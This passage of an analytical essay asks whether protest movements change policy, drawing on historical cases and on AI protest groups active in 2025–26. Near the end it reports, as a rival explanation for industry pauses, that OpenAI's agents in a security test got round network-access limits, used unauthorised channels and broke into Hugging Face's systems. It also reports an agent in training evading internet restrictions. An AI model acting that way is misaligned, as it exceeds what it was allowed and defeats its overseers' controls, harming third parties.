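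He also questions whether the crowd causes the government's fall. A crowd of that size can form only if the police tolerate it or cannot stop it, and if churches, unions or other large institutions help. These conditions might bring a government down without the crowd. In East Germany in 1989, for example, Giugni reports that a January demonstration in Leipzig had 150 to 200 participants, and that the weekly marches from October had at least 110,000. In between, the Soviet Union had loosened its control of Eastern Europe and the communist alliance had begun to crack. The marchers helped to end the regime, but they were able to march in such numbers because it was failing.

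Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, describes the rule as a pattern in past movements that does not guarantee future success. More than 6 percent of Bahrain's population joined the uprising that began in 2011, and it failed. Most of the mass nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5 percent. Chenoweth also warns against chasing the number without building wider support. In an earlier passage quoted by Commons Library, an online archive for campaigners, Chenoweth compares the people in the streets to the tip of an iceberg, with a much larger group of sympathisers below. Those sympathisers may be the people who bring a government down.

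Alexei Anisin objects that the underlying data leave out some failed nonviolent uprisings, according to the encyclopaedia entry *3.5% rule*. This is the same selection problem that affects the famous cases. Chenoweth has since widened the data set.

Numbers still seem to matter. Ozden and Glover, in *What makes a protest movement successful*, find a large body of evidence that large numbers and nonviolence help, but very little evidence that having protesters who turn up repeatedly does. That is a problem for anyone who hopes dedication can replace size, though researchers may have studied commitment less because it is harder to measure than crowd size. The next four cases differ in how many people took part and how much public support they had.

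### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is the clearest case of a modest number of activists helping to stop a profitable technology. Scientists make these crops by altering a plant's genes directly, for example so that it resists insects. *Go Mobilize?*, an essay that looks for lessons for AI protesters, bases its history on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians. (Its author has taken part in AI protests.)

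Green groups began questioning the safety of GM crops in the 1980s, when most Europeans did not know what the technology was, and for years they got little attention. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. In 1997 many European governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. Campaigners next turned to supermarkets, and by spring 1999 all the major chains had removed GM ingredients from their products. That June, five countries refused to approve any new GM crops. The result was a de facto moratorium, a halt in approvals without a legal ban, which lasted into the early 2000s.

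The anti-GM protests were small. Activists dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of Monsanto, the largest company in the field, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. The essay reports finding no demonstration in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people.

Food scares are the best rival explanation. In March 1996, as the first GM crops were arriving in Europe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Officials had insisted for years that beef was safe. News of Dolly, the cloned sheep, followed in February 1997. Neither event involved GM crops, but shoppers who had just learned not to trust the government about beef had little reason to trust it about maize. GM food also offered them almost no benefit, since it was only slightly cheaper. Europeans were much more willing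 to accept similar techniques in medicine, where they could see a benefit.

Retailers may have mattered as much as protesters. A supermarket can change the recipe of a frozen pizza in a few months at little cost, and it risks losing customers if its rivals change theirs first. Some chains might have removed GM ingredients without any campaign, because half of Britain opposed GM crops. Shell also risked losing customers in 1995, when Greenpeace called a boycott over the company's plan to dump the Brent Spar, an oil installation in the North Sea. Sales fell, especially in Germany, and Shell gave up the plan within weeks. Giugni warns that even in a case this simple, someone other than the protesters may have persuaded the company.

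The food scares explain the timing well, but the campaign also needed allies and favorable institutions to turn worry about food into a halt on approvals. Green parties had seats in several national governments, and farmers, consumer groups and religious groups joined the opposition. Member states could set their own rules, so campaigners could win in one country at a time, and a few strict countries could then block decisions for the whole Union. Companies facing a different law in every country began to prefer a single European law, even a strict one.

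The victory lasted. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on roughly 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. One likely reason is that few European farmers ever depended on the crops, so there was no large group of growers to demand them back.

### The Nuclear Freeze

The Nuclear Freeze campaign had far more public support than most protest movements, but it did not get what it asked for. From 1980 it called on the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with inspections. Of the four demands compared here, this one is the closest to a pause in AI development, because rivals would have had to stop together.

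The nuclear freeze campaign grew after arms control had stalled and members of the Reagan administration had talked about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. In June 1982 up to a million people gathered in New York. That November, voters in eight of nine states approved freeze resolutions, and national support was around 70 percent in polls. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, then voted later that month to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze. Many people who supported the freeze evidently voted for a president who opposed it.

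Meyer thinks the campaign mattered anyway. He argues that its pressure led the Reagan administration to return to arms control in the early 1980s, and that this gave Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, the leverage to continue reforms that eventually ended the Cold War. Fuller, drawing on Meyer's earlier work, adds that the movement made Reagan soften his language about nuclear war and strengthened supporters of arms control in Congress. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles.

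But a simpler explanation for that treaty is that Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and Reagan disliked nuclear weapons more than his supporters realised. The negotiations of the early 1980s failed, and the Soviet side walked out in 1983. The two sides agreed only after the leadership in Moscow had changed, and by then the American movement had shrunk. The treaty also followed a proposal Reagan made in 1981, before the largest freeze rallies, though Europeans were already protesting against the missiles.

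These accounts are hard to choose between because, as Meyer points out, officials rarely admit that protesters influenced them, especially on national security. He therefore looks for policy changes that are hard to explain without a movement. Reagan's change of tone before the 1984 election passes that test better than the treaty does. A president facing a popular peace movement at the polls had an obvious reason to sound less warlike, while the treaty required decisions in Moscow that American marchers could influence only indirectly.

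Even a partial success can weaken a movement. Once arms talks resume, people who were afraid of war have less reason to protest, and the coalition splits over whether the talks are enough. The gains also faded. The United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty in 2019, and about 12,000 nuclear weapons still exist.

### ACT UP and AIDS drugs

ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, had far fewer members than the Freeze and faced a much less sympathetic public, but it has a stronger claim to have changed policy. It formed in New York in March 1987, when AIDS was almost always fatal and AZT was the only approved drug to treat the virus. At its height, several hundred people attended its weekly meetings in New York. In a Los Angeles Times poll at the end of 1985, about half of Americans had favoured quarantining people with AIDS.

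Many of those people expected to die within a few years. They had so much to gain from faster access to drugs that being arrested seemed minor, and they were probably less tempted to free ride than most activists.

ACT UP's demands were technical. Standard drug testing took years, and patients who did not qualify for a trial could not get the drug. ACT UP proposed a "parallel track", in which those patients could receive a promising drug while the trial continued. It also objected to trials that gave dying people a placebo or barred them from taking medicines to prevent infections. Some participants secretly shared their pills or took other drugs. This spoiled the results, which gave researchers a scientific reason to listen to the activists.

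The activists combined disruption with expertise. In October 1988 more than 1,000 people besieged the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines, and police arrested about 180 of them. A committee of members studied virology and trial design, at first with help from Iris Long, a retired chemist, so they could give officials a detailed plan the day after a protest. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, endorsed the parallel track in June 1989, and a second drug, ddI, reached patients outside trials that autumn. Activists later won seats on the committees that planned the trials. In 1992 the FDA adopted rules for accelerated approval, which allow a drug onto the market on early evidence if the company keeps studying it.

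Deregulation is the strongest rival explanation. The Reagan administration and the pharmaceutical industry both wanted the FDA to approve drugs faster. In the same month that ACT UP formed, the agency proposed giving experimental drugs to desperately ill patients, which was too early for the group to have caused it. George Bush, then vice president, led a task force that pressed for quicker approvals in 1988. ACT UP was therefore pushing for a change that a conservative government already favoured.

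Deregulation does not explain everything, however. The industry had no particular reason to want patients on its trial committees, or to change who could join a trial. Those changes closely match the activists' demands, and Fauci has credited the activists with changing his mind. Their role in lowering the price of AZT is less certain. In September 1989 seven members got into the New York Stock Exchange and chained themselves to a balcony, and days later the manufacturer cut the price by 20 percent. But new results had just suggested that AZT could help people who had no symptoms yet, which greatly enlarged the market and made a lower price easier to afford.

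ACT UP also failed at much of what it tried. It called for national health care and did not get it. When protesters interrupted a Mass at St Patrick's Cathedral in December 1989, even some sympathisers condemned them. In 1992, after long disputes over how closely to work with government scientists, part of its drug research committee left to form a separate organisation. Accelerated approval outlasted these conflicts. Congress wrote it into law in 2012, and drug companies use it widely for cancer drugs, so they now have a strong interest in keeping it.

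### British climate protest since 2018

Extinction Rebellion, founded in Britain in 2018, set out to apply the research on mass movements directly and adopted the 3.5 percent rule, which in Britain would mean about 2.4 million people. Its protests never came near that size. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* criticises this use of the rule from a sympathetic position. Waging Nonviolence calls the rule's spread to such groups controversial because most of the evidence came from people resisting regimes in poorer countries.

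Extinction Rebellion seemed to win quickly. In April 2019 thousands of people occupied sites in central London for over a week, and police made about 1,100 arrests. On 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. On 27 June Britain became the first large economy to put into law a target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, meaning it would remove as much as it emitted. Parliamentary committees also set up a citizens' assembly on climate change, as the group had demanded, though its conclusions were not binding.

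The protest was less important than the dates make it look. In October 2018, after a United Nations report on the dangers of 1.5 degrees of warming, the government asked its official climate advisers about a net zero target. Extinction Rebellion launched publicly two weeks later. The advisers published their recommendation on 2 May 2019, and the law followed it closely. Theresa May, who was about to resign as prime minister, also wanted an achievement to leave behind. Extinction Rebellion had demanded net zero by 2025, but the law set the target for 2050.

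The occupation may have made the law easier to pass. Worry about the environment reached record levels in British polls that spring, and no major party opposed the target. But nobody has managed to separate the occupation's effect from the effects of the school climate strikes in the same months and a prominent BBC climate documentary broadcast during the occupation.

Later British groups used fewer people and more disruption. Insulate Britain blocked motorways in autumn 2021 to demand that the government insulate the country's homes, starting with social housing. The demand was narrow, and most people had no reason to dislike it. The government refused and obtained court orders against the protesters, and in February 2022 the group announced that it had failed. Just Stop Oil came next. As described earlier, it is impossible to tell whether that group influenced Labour's ban on new oil and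 gas licences.

The 2050 target has survived several changes of prime minister, but it has lost the cross-party support that made it easy to pass. In 2023, Rishi Sunak's government delayed some of the measures for reaching it, and in 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the law that contains it.

### Conditions that recur

The table compares the four cases on the same points.

| | GM crops | Nuclear Freeze | ACT UP | British climate protest |
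|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | Small protests | Up to 1 million at one rally | Hundreds at weekly meetings | Thousands; 1,100 arrests in April 2019 |
| Public support | Half or more in Britain, France and Greece by 1999 | About 70% | Low at first | Broad for the cause |
| Demand | Keep GM crops out | Mutual halt to the arms race | Faster access to drugs | Net zero by 2025 |
| Allies | Green parties, farmers | Members of Congress | Some officials and scientists | Some MPs |
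| Trigger | BSE, Dolly | Talk of nuclear war | AIDS deaths | UN climate report |
| Result | Approvals stopped | No freeze; a treaty in 1987 | New rules for trials and approval | Net zero by 2050 |
| Duration | Decades | Treaty ended in 2019 | Still in use | Law under threat |

The campaign against GM crops and ACT UP's campaign are the clearest successes, and they share three conditions. Each could pressure someone who could grant its demand alone, such as a supermarket, a national government or the FDA. The demands were also fairly easy to grant, since a supermarket could change suppliers and the FDA could keep its power to approve drugs. Finally, each campaign had allies who already wanted something similar. This fits the reanalyses of Gamson's data, in which limited goals and alliances were associated with success.

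Broad public support does not seem to be necessary to win, because ACT UP had little of it. Research summarised in Commons Library's *Protest Movements* suggests that legislators pay attention only when a protest is strong and the public already gives the issue priority. This may not have applied to ACT UP, which needed a decision from an agency rather than a new law. The same summary quotes an expert's guess that how elites receive protesters may explain 80 percent of the variation in results. ACT UP's experience supports the general point that elites' reception matters, though the figure itself is only a guess.

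Every case also had a trigger that the campaign could not have planned. This is a weak condition for success, though, because a trigger is easy to find afterwards. If Oak Ridge had closed its factory in 2023, historians might have credited the film Oppenheimer, which had opened a few weeks before the march.

Failed movements are a harder test of the list of conditions. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities* names the Equal Rights Amendment and the protests against the invasion of Iraq among the best-known failures. Millions of people marched in February 2003, and the invasion began the next month. Their demand was simple, but granting it would have required President Bush to abandon a war he had already prepared. The failure of the amendment, which would have guaranteed women equal rights in the US Constitution, is harder to explain with these conditions. It had broad support, a specific aim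 and allies in both parties, and Congress passed it in 1972. It then needed ratification by 38 states and stopped at 35, after conservative women organised against it. Its allies could not overcome a process that let 13 states block it.

Insulate Britain fails only some of the tests. Its demand was specific and one government could have granted it, but the work would have cost billions of pounds, and no minister wanted to be seen giving in to people who blocked motorways. The GM campaign had an advantage because it is usually easier to block a decision than to obtain a new one, and a few stubborn governments were enough to stop approvals.

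The Townsend Plan, an American campaign for old-age pensions in the 1930s, shows that a large membership cannot replace expertise. Amenta and colleagues report that it quickly gained almost a million members by promising the elderly $200 a month. Opponents then used that figure to discredit the more modest bill the organisation was sponsoring, and its representatives could not give coherent testimony to Congress. A promise that attracts members can therefore make it harder for a group to persuade legislators. The plan itself failed, but the campaign still won something, because the legislators it endorsed increased spending on old-age programmes.

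Four cases and a handful of failures cannot prove which condition matters most, because several conditions usually occur together. The essay *Efficacy of AI Activism* examines six attempts to restrain technologies, all involving some protest or public advocacy. Such a list can show that restraint is possible, but the success rate would also depend on attempts left off the list. A reader commenting on the essay objected that no company in those cases could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers did not consider the technologies vital to national competitiveness.

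That objection has become stronger. *Go Mobilize?* judged that the biotechnology industry had probably outspent AI companies on lobbying, and estimated that it spent over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003, or roughly $25 million a year. In the 2026 election, Leading the Future alone spent at least $54 million. Campaign spending differs from lobbying, but the AI industry is clearly no longer a weaker opponent than the biotechnology industry was.

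The conditions also favour some AI demands over others. A requirement for independent testing resembles ACT UP's demands, because one government could impose it and companies could keep operating. A pause resembles the Freeze. Rivals would have to stop together, companies would lose a great deal of money, and armed forces want the technology. A small group could still campaign for a pause, but the Freeze movement did not achieve its goal even with a million marchers and about 70 percent support.

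## What AI protest groups have done, and what can be traced to them

AI protest groups are tiny compared with the Nuclear Freeze movement. By December 2026 their biggest marches had drawn a few hundred people each, and the groups disagreed about what to demand. Companies and politicians have done or spoken in favour of some of what the groups asked for, but other causes usually explain this better than the protests do.

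### The groups and their demands

PauseAI is the most widespread group, with branches in 17 countries. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Netherlands in May 2023, and that its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter inspired the name. PauseAI wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems, and hopes governments will eventually secure one by treaty. Its members must stay within the law. The group is best known for its marches, but Meindertsma has said that most of its results came from volunteers writing to politicians and meeting them. The American branch, PauseAI US, is a separate organisation under Holly Elmore and also forbids lawbreaking.

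Stop AI began with a split over that rule. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted PauseAI to use civil disobedience, and Elmore told Goldman that she threw them out. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most mental work. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that police arrested three protesters for trespassing in February 2025, at a protest where the group planned to sit down in front of OpenAI's doors.

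Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, leads Stop the AI Race. According to Financial Express (2026), the only demand on the group's website is that the head of every major AI company publicly promise to pause if every other major company credibly does the same. This condition addresses the usual objection that a company that stops alone will only lose ground to its rivals. It also makes the promise easier to make, because a chief executive could make it and never have to stop.

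Pull the Plug is a British group that started in the winter of 2025–26. Its *About Us* calls on the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and make binding decisions about AI. The group's founders include a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, and it uses direct action. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a Guardian report, describes how members interrupted a London dinner at which an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia was speaking. By then the group had about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry.

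ControlAI runs advertising campaigns (it once flew a blimp over an international AI summit) and lobbies British parliamentarians to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It does not hold demonstrations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls it the most professional of the activist groups.

Most of the winning campaigns in the previous section pressured someone who could grant the demand alone. The AI groups have chosen targets that vary widely in their power to do that.

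| Group | Demand | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Temporary pause on the most powerful systems | Several governments together |
| Stop AI | Permanent ban on AGI | Several governments together |
| Stop the AI Race | A promise to pause if all others do | Each company's head |
| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies | The British government |
| ControlAI | Recognition of extinction risk | Individual parliamentarians |

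### Hunger strikes, marches and blockades

In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike outside AI companies. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) reports that Reichstadter began on 1 September outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes, and called on the company to stop its work at once. Days later Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to halt if other companies did too. He ended his strike after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, notes that the strikes got plenty of press coverage and that neither company responded.

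The marches of 2026 drew far more people, although counts vary. PauseAI (2026) claimed that more than 300 people joined a London march it organised with Pull the Plug and others on 28 February. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly after the march, so its count and the peak estimate could both be right. A PauseAI protest in London the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people.

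Trazzi said nearly 200 people joined Stop the AI Race's first march, held in San Francisco in March, and called it the largest AI safety protest in American history. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the turnout between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Financial Express reports about 400 people at the next march there, on 11 July, whereas Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives "over 200", citing the San Francisco Chronicle. Only dozens marched on 17 September, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), though it was a Thursday, which may have kept people away. The demands had also grown to include asking the city to declare an AI emergency and urging employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs.

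On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, there were two protests outside its headquarters. At the first, former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. At noon, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the entrance and police arrested four of them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO* reports about three dozen people at 11:00, while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports more than 100. The lower figure is from before the blockade, so more people may have arrived later.

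| 2026 | Place | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day |
| March | San Francisco | A few dozen to nearly 200 |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Over 200 to about 400 |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Dozens |
| 19 November | San Francisco | About 36 by 11:00, over 100 in all |
| 19 November | New York | About 30 |
| November | London | Hundreds |

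Yeni Şafak reported the last of these, a PauseAI UK march for an immediate pause. The largest American protest drew 400 people, about half the average turnout in counties that held a Tea Party rally. That turnout would have to grow 30,000-fold to satisfy the 3.5 percent rule.

Another hunger strike began outside Anthropic in late November. The striker, Elliot Callender, demanded that Anthropic stop recursive self-improvement (RSI), stop training AI, spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and put a warning on its products headed "AI might kill everyone" (Davis, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*). No company would agree to all of that. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Tom's Hardware) mentions a more modest request, that Californians phone Governor Gavin Newsom and ask for a legislative session on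 RSI. Callender, who is 22, was still fasting on 2 December, the tenth day (Pho 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*).

### Threats and attacks

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside. Callers had told police that Kirchner, Stop AI's co-founder, was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. Stop AI said a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from buying weapons. The group denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing when Goldman wrote about the case in April 2026.

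On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break in. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

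Both groups condemned the attack and denied that Moreno-Gama had ever been a member. PauseAI acknowledged that he had posted 34 messages on its public chat server in two years, and said none contained an explicit call to violence. Stop AI said that he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after he was told yes.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody advocates violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said instead that nonviolent protest gives such people "something other than violence to do". Transformer's essay on the need for a broader movement argues that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe have not led to the violence one would expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

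The case of one alleged attacker, who averaged fewer than two messages a month on PauseAI's server, cannot settle whether protest groups calm people or inflame them. Both could be true, since a group might calm most of its members while its slogans inflame a stranger who reads them alone. The damage to the groups' reputations is easier to see. Reporters asked PauseAI US about the attack while it was preparing a lawful demonstration at the Capitol, and Elmore complained of being smeared. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names and their founders once worked together, so the public may well confuse them. A radical group seems least likely to make a moderate one look better when people confuse the two.

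### No measured effect on opinion

The organisers and reporters who describe these protests don't provide any surveys taken before and after them, so we have no measure of their effect on public opinion. Transformer mentions research by Social Change Lab which found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. That may help a speaker choose a topic, but it doesn't show whether a march changes anyone's mind.

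In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of American voters who thought AI could get out of control hardly changed between August 2025 and October 2026. The 2025 hunger strikes and the first three San Francisco marches all took place between those two polls. If they had a large effect on this belief nationally, something else must have cancelled it out. A small effect, or one confined to San Francisco, would not show up in such a poll. The protests may also have made AI a higher priority for people who were already worried, which the question doesn't measure.

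There is better evidence that news about AI affects the groups. According to Formosa Deportiva, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the website Hugging Face in July 2026. In the September week when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, sign-ups reached 681, nearly 14 times the rate before the break-in. Yet Stop the AI Race's march that month drew only dozens. The two groups recruit separately, and filling in a form takes much less effort than marching through a city on a working day.

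### How to trace an outcome

A group has a stronger claim to an outcome if it made the demand before the decision-maker acted, if the decision-maker mentions the group, and if nothing else explains the decision equally well. Timing alone is weak evidence of influence, because by now some group has asked for almost every possible limit on AI. A decision-maker's silence about a group is also weak evidence that the group had no influence, because officials rarely admit that protesters influenced them, as David Meyer found with the Nuclear Freeze.

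Invented numbers show how weak. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that protests influenced a company's decision. Suppose also that an executive would mention the protesters 40 percent of the time if they had influenced the decision, and 5 percent of the time if they hadn't. If the executive says nothing about them, then

chance of influence = (0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 7 percent.

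An acknowledgement would raise the chance that the protest had an effect from 10 percent to about 47 percent, while the lack of one lowers it only to 7 percent. It is therefore worth looking for an acknowledgement, but its absence is weak evidence, and the judgment usually depends on how good the rival explanations are.

### Signatures in Parliament and a letter to DeepMind

ControlAI's clearest achievement is persuading members of both Houses of the British Parliament to sign its statement on extinction risk. The group wrote the statement and asked for signatures, so the signatures can be traced to its work. Some signatories may already have been worried, since the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a similar warning in 2023, but they would not have signed this statement without a campaign.

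The signatures may not mean much, because a politician risks little by signing a statement and can still vote against a bill that would slow AI companies down. Transformer noted in its coverage of the February 2026 London march that Britain still lacked even the most basic AI regulation. In Gamson's terms, ControlAI has won acceptance without new advantages. The signatures could still help later, because a minister drafting a bill would know whom to approach first.

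PauseAI UK's claim to have changed Google DeepMind's practice is less certain. In 2025 it organised an open letter to the company's head, Demis Hassabis, which it says 60 policymakers signed. Reporting on the letter established that DeepMind had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without first giving the British government's AI Security Institute access to it. PauseAI's organisers point out that the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter.

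This resembles the successes of earlier movements because the complaint was narrow and one company could easily fix the problem. But DeepMind may have planned to give access anyway, or it may have reacted to the press coverage, which PauseAI helped to produce. A statement from the institute or the company about when they agreed on access would be better evidence than the sequence of dates.

### State laws

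The protest groups have a weak claim to credit for the state AI laws. California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it after AI companies opposed it. He signed a narrower one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, in the last days of Reichstadter's hunger strike. The timing alone doesn't show that the strike had an effect, since the bill had been before the legislature for months. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, while Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop altogether.

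New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before any of the hunger strikes. Both laws require transparency, which professional policy organisations and the legislators who wrote the bills had been promoting, and neither pauses AI development. Campaign spending in 2026 is not a good explanation for the laws either, because both bills had passed by then. It is more likely to affect the next round of laws.

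In 2025 the US Senate rejected a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, with 99 senators voting against it. PauseAI had campaigned against the proposal, but Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, credits popular opposition that reached senators through figures such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Senator Marsha Blackburn. He thinks PauseAI's contribution was tiny by comparison. His essay argues that genuine public feeling works better than an organised movement, so he has a reason to play down PauseAI's role. Still, the vote needed many Republicans, and Bannon had far more influence with them than PauseAI did.

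### The companies' calls to slow down

In September 2026 the companies came closer to the protesters' language than they had before. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Later that month OpenAI said it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

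The protesters had asked first, as Trazzi had made his conditional demand to DeepMind a year earlier and repeated it at the marches in March and July. Stop the AI Race can also point to Hassabis, who answered "I think so" in January 2026 when a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a collective pause. But he was answering a journalist, and the group had not yet held its first march. Neither Amodei nor Altman promised to pause if everyone else did, so even in September the group did not get what it had asked for.

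Press accounts of the marches quote no executive who credits the protesters. Financial Express noted in July that the companies had not directly responded to Stop the AI Race. Protesters, however, often cite executives. In March, Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* quoted Trazzi saying that the heads of the companies admit the risk is real. Anthropic made a similar admission in November, when it acknowledged in its share prospectus that letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised would be unsafe. The rally that called for a ban on RSI cannot have prompted this admission, because it took place after the prospectus was filed.

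The Hugging Face break-in is the strongest rival explanation for the September statements. During a security test, OpenAI's agents got round the limits on their network access, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report dates the start of the attack to 11 July, the day of the San Francisco march, so the dates alone can't show whether the march or the break-in led to the statements. But OpenAI called the break-in a warning about increasingly capable agents, and the Press Trust of India reported that the September pause followed another incident, in which an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. The companies had also ignored ten months of hunger strikes and marches, then changed their position about two months after the break-in.

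Employees are another likely cause. Coxon resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's essay appeared, and OpenAI's staff had already shown their influence in the dispute over their president's donation to Leading the Future. Pressure from employees also overlaps with protest, as when Coxon spoke at a rally outside Anthropic in November. If marches persuade engineers to resign or complain, protest could affect companies even if no executive noticed the marches. But Coxon resigned before the march that urged employees to leave, and David Krueger, who runs the AI risk group Evitable, doubted that the November protests would sway Anthropic's remaining staff, telling reporters that some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

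Campaign money explains Anthropic's position better than OpenAI's. Anthropic was already helping to fund Public First's campaign, so an essay in favour of restraint fitted its politics. OpenAI's president was a donor to the opposing network, yet Altman endorsed the essay. A frightening incident inside OpenAI explains his endorsement more easily than money does.

The protests may still have had a smaller effect. For months before the break-in, protesters outside the companies' offices had called for a pause that would bind every company. This made the idea familiar, and executives who needed a response could have picked it up. But the same idea was in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, and AI researchers had discussed it for years, so executives could have learned of it without Trazzi.

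### The dispute over a mass movement

Leicht's essay, from around September 2025, is the fullest case against trying to turn these groups into a mass movement. He first argues that the right rules for AI change as the technology does. For example, a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already have been unworkable when he wrote. A small group of experts can drop an outdated demand in a week, but members of a mass movement are committed to it and tend to treat any change as betrayal.

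A movement also needs to know whether it is winning. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can observe the risk of extinction from AI falling in the same way. Leicht therefore expects an AI movement to drift towards issues with more visible results, such as jobs or the environment, and to end up demanding rules that do little about advanced AI.

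His most original objection is that wealthy funders can discredit the support that already exists. Politicians care little about an anti-AI group's 5,000 votes, he argues, unless those voters seem to reflect a wider mood. Once opponents can show that wealthy funders built the group, even spontaneous support looks manufactured. He also argues that outsiders barely distinguish one AI safety organisation from another, so a protester's worst behaviour will also hurt the reputation of the experts who brief ministers. He would rather fund narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

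Some of what has happened since supports him. Pull the Plug has an anonymous backer from the AI industry, which is the kind of fact an opponent would publicise. After the attack on Altman's home, reporters quickly turned their attention to PauseAI. An organiser in PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. Stop AI has directed some of its protests at potential allies. In February 2025 one of its protesters took the stage at a conference of effective altruists, whose movement supplies much of AI safety's funding, and shouted insults at the speaker and the audience.

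PauseAI's organisers reply that public anger about AI is growing whether or not anyone organises it, and that without a group focused on catastrophe it will be directed at other issues. The local votes against data centres support the first claim. The organisers also think Leicht overrates expert advice. According to them, a member of the European Parliament said she agreed with them but could not act without more public support. Polls had found widespread worry about AI for years, but when one Australian volunteer first met with a politician's staffer, the staffer said no constituent had ever raised AI with the office.

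To handle changing demands, PauseAI proposes that policy organisations draft the rules while the movement supplies the voters. It treats the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and says it would support a better one. To keep national branches from drifting, the central organisation licenses them and can revoke the licence. ACT UP shows that a protest group can handle technical demands, but its members had far more at stake personally, and it eventually split. PauseAI has not yet had to apply its safeguards to a mass membership. Its organisers say it has spent less than $600,000 in total since 2023, about a ninetieth of what Leading the Future spent on the midterms.

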